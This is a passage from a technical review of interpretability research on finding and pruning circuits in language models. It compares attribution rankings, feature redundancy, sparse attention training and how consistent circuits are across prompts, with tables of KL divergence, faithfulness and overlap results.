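- **RelP:** the same method as above, adapted to cross-layer transcoders.
- **FAP-Synergy:** FAP with a bonus for features that work well in combination.

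Because a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, FAP adds up its estimated effects through all of them:

FAP(f, t) = Σ_s Δa(f, t) · W(f, s) · ∇m(s, t)

Here Δa(f, t) is the difference between the feature's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts at position t, W(f, s) is the vector it writes to layer s per unit of activation, and ∇m(s, t) is the gradient of the metric at that layer and position. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and each unit of activation changes the metric by +0.10, +0.05 and −0.02 through three layers. Its score is 2 × (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02) = 0.26. The ranking uses the absolute value of the score.

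FAP-Synergy re-ranks only the features near the cut-off. It pairs each one, b, with eight features c that are safely inside the circuit, and calculates

Syn(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

where M is how far the metric recovers from its baseline with those features. If b and c recover 0.1 each on their own and 0.5 together, their synergy is 0.3. The program takes the median over the eight partners, rescales it and adds three times the result to the feature's FAP score. It ignores negative synergies.

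The two outcome measures are KL divergence and faithfulness. KL divergence compares the original model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the replacement model restricted to the kept features, and is 0 when they match perfectly. Faithfulness is calculated from the difference between the scores of just two tokens, the right and wrong answers, with a fully corrupted run as the baseline.

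The table shows the average KL divergence on 2,000 indirect-object prompts:

| Model | Ranking | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| | Direct ablation | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| | Activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
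| Gemma-2-2B | FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | FAP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | RelP | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| | Direct ablation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| | Activation | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

FAP-Synergy clearly outperformed FAP only at K = 50, where direct ablation did slightly better than FAP-Synergy on Gemma. The pattern was similar on a second task, predicting argument names in Python documentation, but the gaps were smaller. On that task, RelP slightly outperformed FAP at K = 800 for both models.

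Average faithfulness on the indirect-object prompts was as follows:

| Model | Ranking | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | FAP-Synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| | FAP | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| | RelP | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FAP-Synergy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| | FAP | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
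| | RelP | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The choice of ranking therefore matters most where every circuit is poor. A person could label 50 nodes, but even the best 50 recover only about a third of the behaviour. On Gemma, the standard deviation of faithfulness between prompts also ranged from 0.38 to 0.77, so a circuit can be far more or less faithful on a particular prompt than on average.

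FAP-Synergy with 50 nodes matches FAP with 75, which Chen and colleagues say reduces the work of interpreting features by a third. That holds for a single prompt if every node is a different feature. Over a whole dataset, the same features recur and need only one description each. At K = 100, the 2,000 Llama prompts had up to 200,000 nodes in total but only about 4,400 different features, so the reduction over the dataset could be larger or smaller than a third.

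They also report that a random choice of active features needs about 4,000 to match FAP with 100, or 40 times as many. But Llama had only 4,188 active nodes on an average prompt, so the random circuit had to include nearly all of them. Ranking by activation is a more informative baseline, and it needs somewhat under 400 nodes on Llama and between 400 and 800 on Gemma to match FAP with 100. The study doesn't test the influence ranking that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs, so it doesn't show whether FAP would improve on the most common way of pruning those graphs.

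Smaller circuits had features that were easier to describe. Chen and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another write new examples from the description, then checked whether those examples activated the feature. On the Python task in Llama, the average score for FAP-Synergy was 0.77 at K = 50 and 0.64 at K = 100. But making a circuit smaller can remove a feature that explains how the circuit works. In "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", one feature marks the "and" that joins the two names. Both versions of FAP kept it at K = 100 and dropped it at K = 50.

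### Why the gradient rankings converge and direct ablation stalls

FAP, FAP-Synergy and RelP give almost the same results from about K = 400 features upward. They mostly disagree about features near the cut-off, some of which have sizeable effects when the circuit has only 50 features. A circuit of 400 includes nearly all the features that any of the three methods ranks highly, so the remaining disagreements hardly matter. The similar results don't show that the rankings are right, because all three methods start from gradients that treat features one at a time and could therefore miss the same features.

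Direct ablation improves much less than FAP as the circuit grows. Going from 50 nodes to 800 lowers its KL divergence on Llama only from 1.26 to 1.13, while FAP's falls from 1.33 to 0.22. Chen and colleagues found that replacing most features individually had no measurable effect. On average, only about 185 features per prompt had any effect on Gemma, and about 255 on Llama. The rest tie at zero, so the ranking beyond that point is effectively random.

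Ties can't be the whole explanation. Nearly all of direct ablation's top 200 features on Llama should have nonzero scores, yet between K = 50 and K = 200 its KL divergence falls by only 0.04, while FAP's falls by 0.48. The likely reason is that each score measures the effect of removing one feature while thousands of others remain, but a pruned circuit has to work with thousands removed.

### Features that back each other up

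Chen and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy and compensation: when one feature is gone, others do its job. A small example shows how this can make a ranking discard a whole group. Suppose features A and B both have a value of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is A + B, capped at 1. Either feature is enough, so this is an OR. Compare it with an AND, in which the metric is A × B and both features are necessary:

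| Test | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the metric when A alone is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Rise from 0 when A alone is restored | 1 | 0 |
| Rise when both are restored | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy | −1 | +1 |

The OR case is the kind of redundancy that Mueller described in 2024. Each feature scores zero because the other remains when it is removed alone. Pruning every feature that scores zero therefore removes both, and the metric falls from 1 to 0. The same would happen with ten features that do the same job.

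The plain gradient also fails here. On the clean prompt, A + B is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either feature has no effect. Integrated gradients also gives zero if only one feature changes. If both change together from 0 to 1, the metric rises during the first half of the path and is flat during the second, so each feature has an average slope of 0.5 and gets half the credit. The best method in MIB changes the whole input at once, so features change together, which may be part of why it did better than testing edges individually.

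In a real model, one feature rarely replaces another perfectly, so gradients are probably small instead of zero. Ranking depends only on their order, which could explain why FAP keeps finding useful features after direct ablation stops finding them. Rounding could also contribute, because a tiny effect can disappear when a program subtracts two nearly equal outputs, and computing a gradient doesn't require that subtraction.

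FAP-Synergy helps mainly with the AND case. If A is already in the circuit and B is just below the cut-off, their positive synergy can get B included. In the OR case, the synergy is negative, so B gets no bonus. If both features fall below the cut-off, the program doesn't compare them with each other, because it tests boundary features only against features already safely in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues found both kinds of pair involving one Llama feature, which detects words beginning with J. Its synergy with a feature for given names was +0.156, so the two together contributed more than the sum of their separate effects. Its synergy with a feature specifically for "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that those two carry overlapping evidence. FAP had placed the J feature slightly below the cut-off, and FAP-Synergy restored it to the circuit.

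Removing features one at a time and permanently, as ACDC does with edges, avoids losing the whole group. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the metric, so B stays. The resulting circuit is faithful but includes only one of the two routes, and which one depends on the testing order. A completeness test would reveal the missing route.

### Training a model to have simpler graphs

Researchers can also change the model so that its graph is simpler, instead of choosing better from a complicated graph. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this for attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). In each attention head, they gave every connection from one position to another a gate that is either open or closed. They then trained an existing model further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding its prediction error near a target. Training puts more weight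 on accuracy when the error rises above the target and closes more gates when it falls below.

In GPT-2, only 0.22 percent of the attention connections remained active. The target for the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model, and the final error was within 0.01 of the target. An increase of 0.02 means that the model gives the correct next token about 2 percent less probability on average. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44 percent of the connections remained. Its target was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original model, or about 4 percent less probability. OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

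To see how this affected attribution graphs, Draye and colleagues trained a separate cross-layer transcoder for each version of GPT-2. An edge between features at different positions often passes through many attention heads. They measured one head's share of an edge by calculating the edge's strength with and without the paths through that head. They did the same for single connections within a head.

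Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of an edge's strength. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" lead directly to the answer, "small". Five heads carried 80 percent of that effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero.

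With so few connections left, the researchers could also trace why those heads attended to "large", an explanation that ordinary attribution graphs leave out. Features for "opposite" and "large" made the key at that word a good match for the heads' query at the end of the prompt.

These results concern the number of heads and connections that carry each edge, not the number of features in the graph, so a reader might still have to label just as many nodes. Penalising connections should leave fewer heads that duplicate one another, which would reduce the OR problem for attention. But Draye and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the MLPs have no such penalty.

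The simpler graph also describes a different model. The sparse version can match the original's prediction error, and even most of its outputs, without reaching its answers in the same way, so someone explaining a model already in use can't assume that the sparse version's circuits apply to it. Someone who can deploy the sparse version instead avoids this problem but has to do the extra training, accept slightly higher error and train a new transcoder. Draye and colleagues considered training transcoders for OLMo-7B too expensive, so their evidence on attribution graphs comes only from GPT-2, which they had trained on passages of just 64 tokens.

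## Whether circuits agree across prompts and datasets (2026)

A circuit averaged over many prompts might describe one mechanism the model uses every time, or a mixture of mechanisms that never work together on any single prompt. Marks and colleagues found such mixtures in their clustered circuits only by reading the features. Several studies from 2026 instead measure how far circuits from different prompts or datasets agree. Most of these circuits consist of attention heads, MLPs or neurons, so the results only partly apply to dictionary features.

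### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that a task's circuit should be consistent (most of the same units recur from prompt to prompt) and specific (it differs from the circuits for other tasks). They tested both properties in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, naming the indirect object, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

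For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's units by estimated effect and kept the top 10 percent in their main analysis. The task circuit S_P contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of these single-prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit C_i that the task circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) · Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

If a prompt's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them are in the task circuit, that prompt contributes 0.75. The main results use P = 50 percent. If the top 10 percent were chosen at random, no unit would come close to appearing in half of the circuits, so reuse would be zero.

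To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set one task's circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell on every task:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A from ablating A's circuit − average drop on A from ablating another task's circuit

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is only 2 points. The table shows the results for two ranking methods.

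| Units | Ranking | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. On most tasks, ablating either kind did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so a researcher who ran only that test would have accepted both.

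The size of the units explains much of this pattern. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, and the addition circuits that integrated gradients found in it contained an average of 23.7 MLPs and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 22, whatever the task, so high consistency and low specificity are almost guaranteed. The effect is weaker in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits include more heads. Even so, the six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. An MLP takes part in many computations at once, so knowing that it matters reveals little about how the model does a particular task.

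The choice of ranking method also affected a circuit's contents, more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLPs, circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

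### The same test on dictionary features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using a separate SAE for the residual stream after each layer. Here they express the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's original accuracy.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
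| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features behaved much like neurons on both measures, although their task circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. On the science questions and true-or-false logic, feature reuse was only 2 to 5 percent. When Li and Subramani required a feature to appear on 75 percent of prompts, reuse was no higher than 8.4 percent on any task.

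The indirect-object result shows a risk of averaging circuits across prompts, because keeping only the features common to most prompts would have removed the part of the circuit that selects the correct name. Ablating the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. But ablating each prompt's own top 10 percent of features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The single-prompt circuits are also larger, which may account for some of the extra damage.

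Reuse can be low even when the model uses the same mechanism across prompts, because different features can play the same role, as with the features that promote "during". Larger SAEs, which tend to split features further, gave similar reuse on two tasks and slightly lower reuse on addition.

The ablations may also understate what the features do. Li and Subramani held the SAE's error term fixed, so any task information in it survived the ablation. On their prompts, the error term's share of the variance ranged from 6 percent at layer 0 to 53 percent at layer 22. They studied features in only one model and did not test cross-layer transcoders, so the result is preliminary for attribution graphs.

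### Changing the inputs but not the task

Circuits can also differ because several sets of parts would work equally well and the discovery method returns only one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this explanation on circuits made of edges between attention heads and MLPs in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and the model should then repeat the target.

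The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They made four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control set that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five conditions, they drew three independent sets of words and prompts and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 75 circuits in all. The repeated draws provide a baseline for how much circuits differ within the same condition.

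| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands have an average overlap of only 0.37. The baseline, the overlap between two circuits for the same band, is only 0.39, so most of the variation comes from rerunning the extraction on new words rather than from specialisation to a band. Even so, a circuit from one draw performs about as well on another draw of the same band as on its own. The ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model.

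The circuits also work on one another's bands with little loss. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition were mostly unstable, and just 1 to 2 percent appeared in all three draws. The paper calls this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look different but the differences have little effect on what they do.

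Averaging obscures one sizeable difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 percent accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7 percent on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits keep more edges, including most of those in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, but it also means some prompts need edges that ACDC drops when run only on common words. Comparing circuits of equal size would show whether the difference remains.

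The researchers replicated the main result on subject-verb agreement with 75 more circuits. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits for the same band, and transferred well. The earlier difference between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models, so it is probably not a general effect of word frequency.

These circuits don't distinguish token positions, and resampling directly changed activations only at the five repeated words, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ. Two circuits could therefore share an edge but depend on it at different positions, or use it to carry different features. The paper says both kinds of specialisation are outside its scope, and calls it an open question whether feature circuits vary in the same way.

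### Circuits that depend on the form of the prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, varied the form of the prompt instead of the frequency of its words, and reached a different conclusion. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task, using 15 wordings and two orders of names. In the earlier example with Mary and John, where John is the giver, the answer is the first name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, Kelly.

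The nodes in these circuits are heads, MLPs and token embeddings. The edges are what Franco and colleagues call signals. A signal is the part of one component's output that lies along a particular direction to which a later attention head responds. These directions come from the head's own weights, so the method needs no trained dictionary. To explain why a head attends to a word, it:

1. divides the input to the head into candidate signals;
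2. ranks them by their estimated effect on the attention to that word;
3. removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold;
4. keeps the removed signals as edges and repeats the process for the attention heads that produced them.

Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of names, and wording made no clear difference within a cluster. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the prompts' wording. Averaging over all the prompts would therefore combine systematically different circuits in both models, and avoiding this would require splitting the prompts differently for each model. Haklay and colleagues' schemas separate the two name orders, which suits GPT-2 Small, but they don't separate the wordings.

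GPT-2's two clusters seem to differ in the signals that head 9 in layer 9 receives. The head helps copy the right name to the output in both clusters, but its inputs are very different. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, that signal can't identify it, and head 9 receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

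This is more informative than a list of shared heads, which would have included head 9 for both circuits without showing the difference. But the explanation depends on one representative circuit per cluster and on labels written by a language model. In the researchers' own test, 63 percent of GPT-2's signals had a label that predicted where they were active better than chance. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so part of each mechanism is missing.

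### Features that recur across attribution graphs

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, provide evidence from dictionary features. They built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders, mainly for Gemma-2-2B, but changed what the graphs explain. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Its score is

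S = θ · x

where x is the residual stream at one layer and θ is the direction that the probe has learned for the concept. Palit and colleagues trace this score back through the features instead of tracing the next token. If a prompt quotes an abusive message and the model predicts "removed", an ordinary graph explains "removed", while theirs explains how the model came to represent the message as toxic.

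They compared the graphs of 100 prompts for each of four concepts. The graphs differed in many of their features but had some in common. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, depending on the concept and layer. Toxicity and sentiment had the strongest and most stable pattern. Reasoning had a weaker one, and truthfulness differed most between the two layers tested. Individual features had the following presence rates:

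| Concept | What the feature responds to | Graphs that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Insults about mental capacity | About half of the prompts |
| Sentiment | Apparently the type of text, whether positive or negative | 87 of 100 |
| Sentiment | Positive superlatives | More than half of the positive prompts |
| Reasoning | Either-or comparisons | 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts |

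Palit and colleagues interpret the recurring features as a common core beneath the variation. However, their choice of features makes some recurrence likely, because a feature that appears on only a few prompts is a poor predictor of scores across all of them. The comparison with a random feature also doesn't show how often the recurring features appear. If a random feature appeared in 2 percent of graphs, a feature 6 times as common would still appear in only 12 percent.

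A common feature may also reflect the dataset more than the concept. The sentiment feature that appeared in 87 of 100 graphs was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so its activation can't be used to distinguish them. The comparison feature for reasoning probably recurs because many of the multi-step questions involve choosing between two things.

Palit and colleagues also ablated the features that appeared in a prompt's concept graph but not in its next-token graph. For toxicity, this lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. These features therefore affect the score, but the experiment removed a different set for each prompt, so it doesn't show that the recurring features would be enough on their own.

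### When different circuits mean different mechanisms

All these studies found that circuits vary, but they disagree about whether the variation reflects different mechanisms or different selections from redundant parts. Franco and colleagues, for example, take the different inputs to GPT-2's head 9 as evidence of distinct mechanisms for identifying the name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reinterprets this finding. Because the head keeps the same general role, the paper compares the case to its own circuits, which differ in structure but perform the same function.

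Part of this disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. If a mechanism is the rule that turns a prompt into an answer, the model could follow the rule "give the name that appears only once" for both name orders. If a mechanism is the steps the model uses to apply the rule, marking the second item in a pair is a different mechanism from matching a more general structure. The factual question is whether the model could use the same parts for both name orders.

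Overlap between circuits can't answer that question, even when the circuits form clear clusters. A greedy method such as ACDC has to choose between interchangeable routes, and a small but systematic difference between two datasets could tip the choice each time. A transfer test can distinguish the two explanations. For GPT-2's name orders, a researcher would:

1. draw several independent sets of prompts for each name order, with different names in each set;
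2. find a circuit of the same size for each set;
3. run every circuit on new prompts of both kinds with everything outside the circuit ablated;
4. compare its accuracy on the other name order with its accuracy on a fresh set of the same order.

The last step provides the baseline. If a circuit does equally well on a fresh set and on the other order, the parts needed for one order are enough for the other, and the structural differences come mostly from how parts were selected. If it does well on a fresh set but fails on the other order, the two orders depend on different parts.

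*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a control showing that the test can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was only 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing between the two rules' answers.

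According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer between their groups of prompts. Their clusters are still worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, changing the order of names changes which cues identify the answer, whereas changing word frequency leaves the copying rule intact. Second, their method is less likely than ACDC to discard a backup route, because it keeps removing signals until the head stops attending to the word. If either of two signals would have been enough to keep the head attending, both end up in the circuit.

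For feature circuits, failure to transfer is harder to interpret. A circuit found on prompts about Mary might fail on prompts about Kelly only because it lacks a feature for "Kelly". In that case, it would also fail the baseline test on new prompts with the same name order. The researcher could then group features with the same role into supernodes and transfer the groups. Successful transfer can also be misleading, because a circuit built from a mixed dataset or with a very loose threshold may contain both mechanisms and work on every prompt.

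### How the choice of ablation changes the result

The result of a transfer test also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) raised this problem early, when it re-examined a published circuit of attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The original researchers had mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit. The paper compared this with ablating edges, and with resampling, which replaces an activation with its value on another prompt.

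Resampling gave systematically lower faithfulness than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers ablated nodes. This is probably because a mean over many names favours none of them, while a value from another prompt can promote a wrong one. Faithfulness also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. According to the paper, some methods give scores above 100 percent or below 0, and the original researchers might have included different edges if they had used one of those methods.

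Whether a test ablates nodes or edges can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only about 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. But this restores most of the connections that pruning had removed, so it doesn't test whether the selected edges are enough. Tests that ablate only nodes in feature circuits have the same limitation.

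The small advantage that circuits had on their own frequency band also depends on the ablation. With resampling, it was 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy and statistically significant in all five models. The paper attributes the advantage to resampling because it disappeared when the researchers set activations to zero. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, leaving little room for a difference to appear. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but no longer significant. The evidence that the circuits are largely interchangeable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the remaining advantage is an artefact of resampling.

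Comparisons between circuits can be more stable than faithfulness scores. When Li and Subramani replaced zero ablation with mean ablation, the average specificity gap under integrated gradients remained much larger for neuron circuits, rising from 29.4 to 36.1 points, than for circuits of heads and MLPs, where it rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points. Individual results changed more. For Llama-3.2-3B Instruct under RelP, the extra damage from ablating a neuron circuit instead of a random one fell from 49 to 36 percent of the model's original accuracy.
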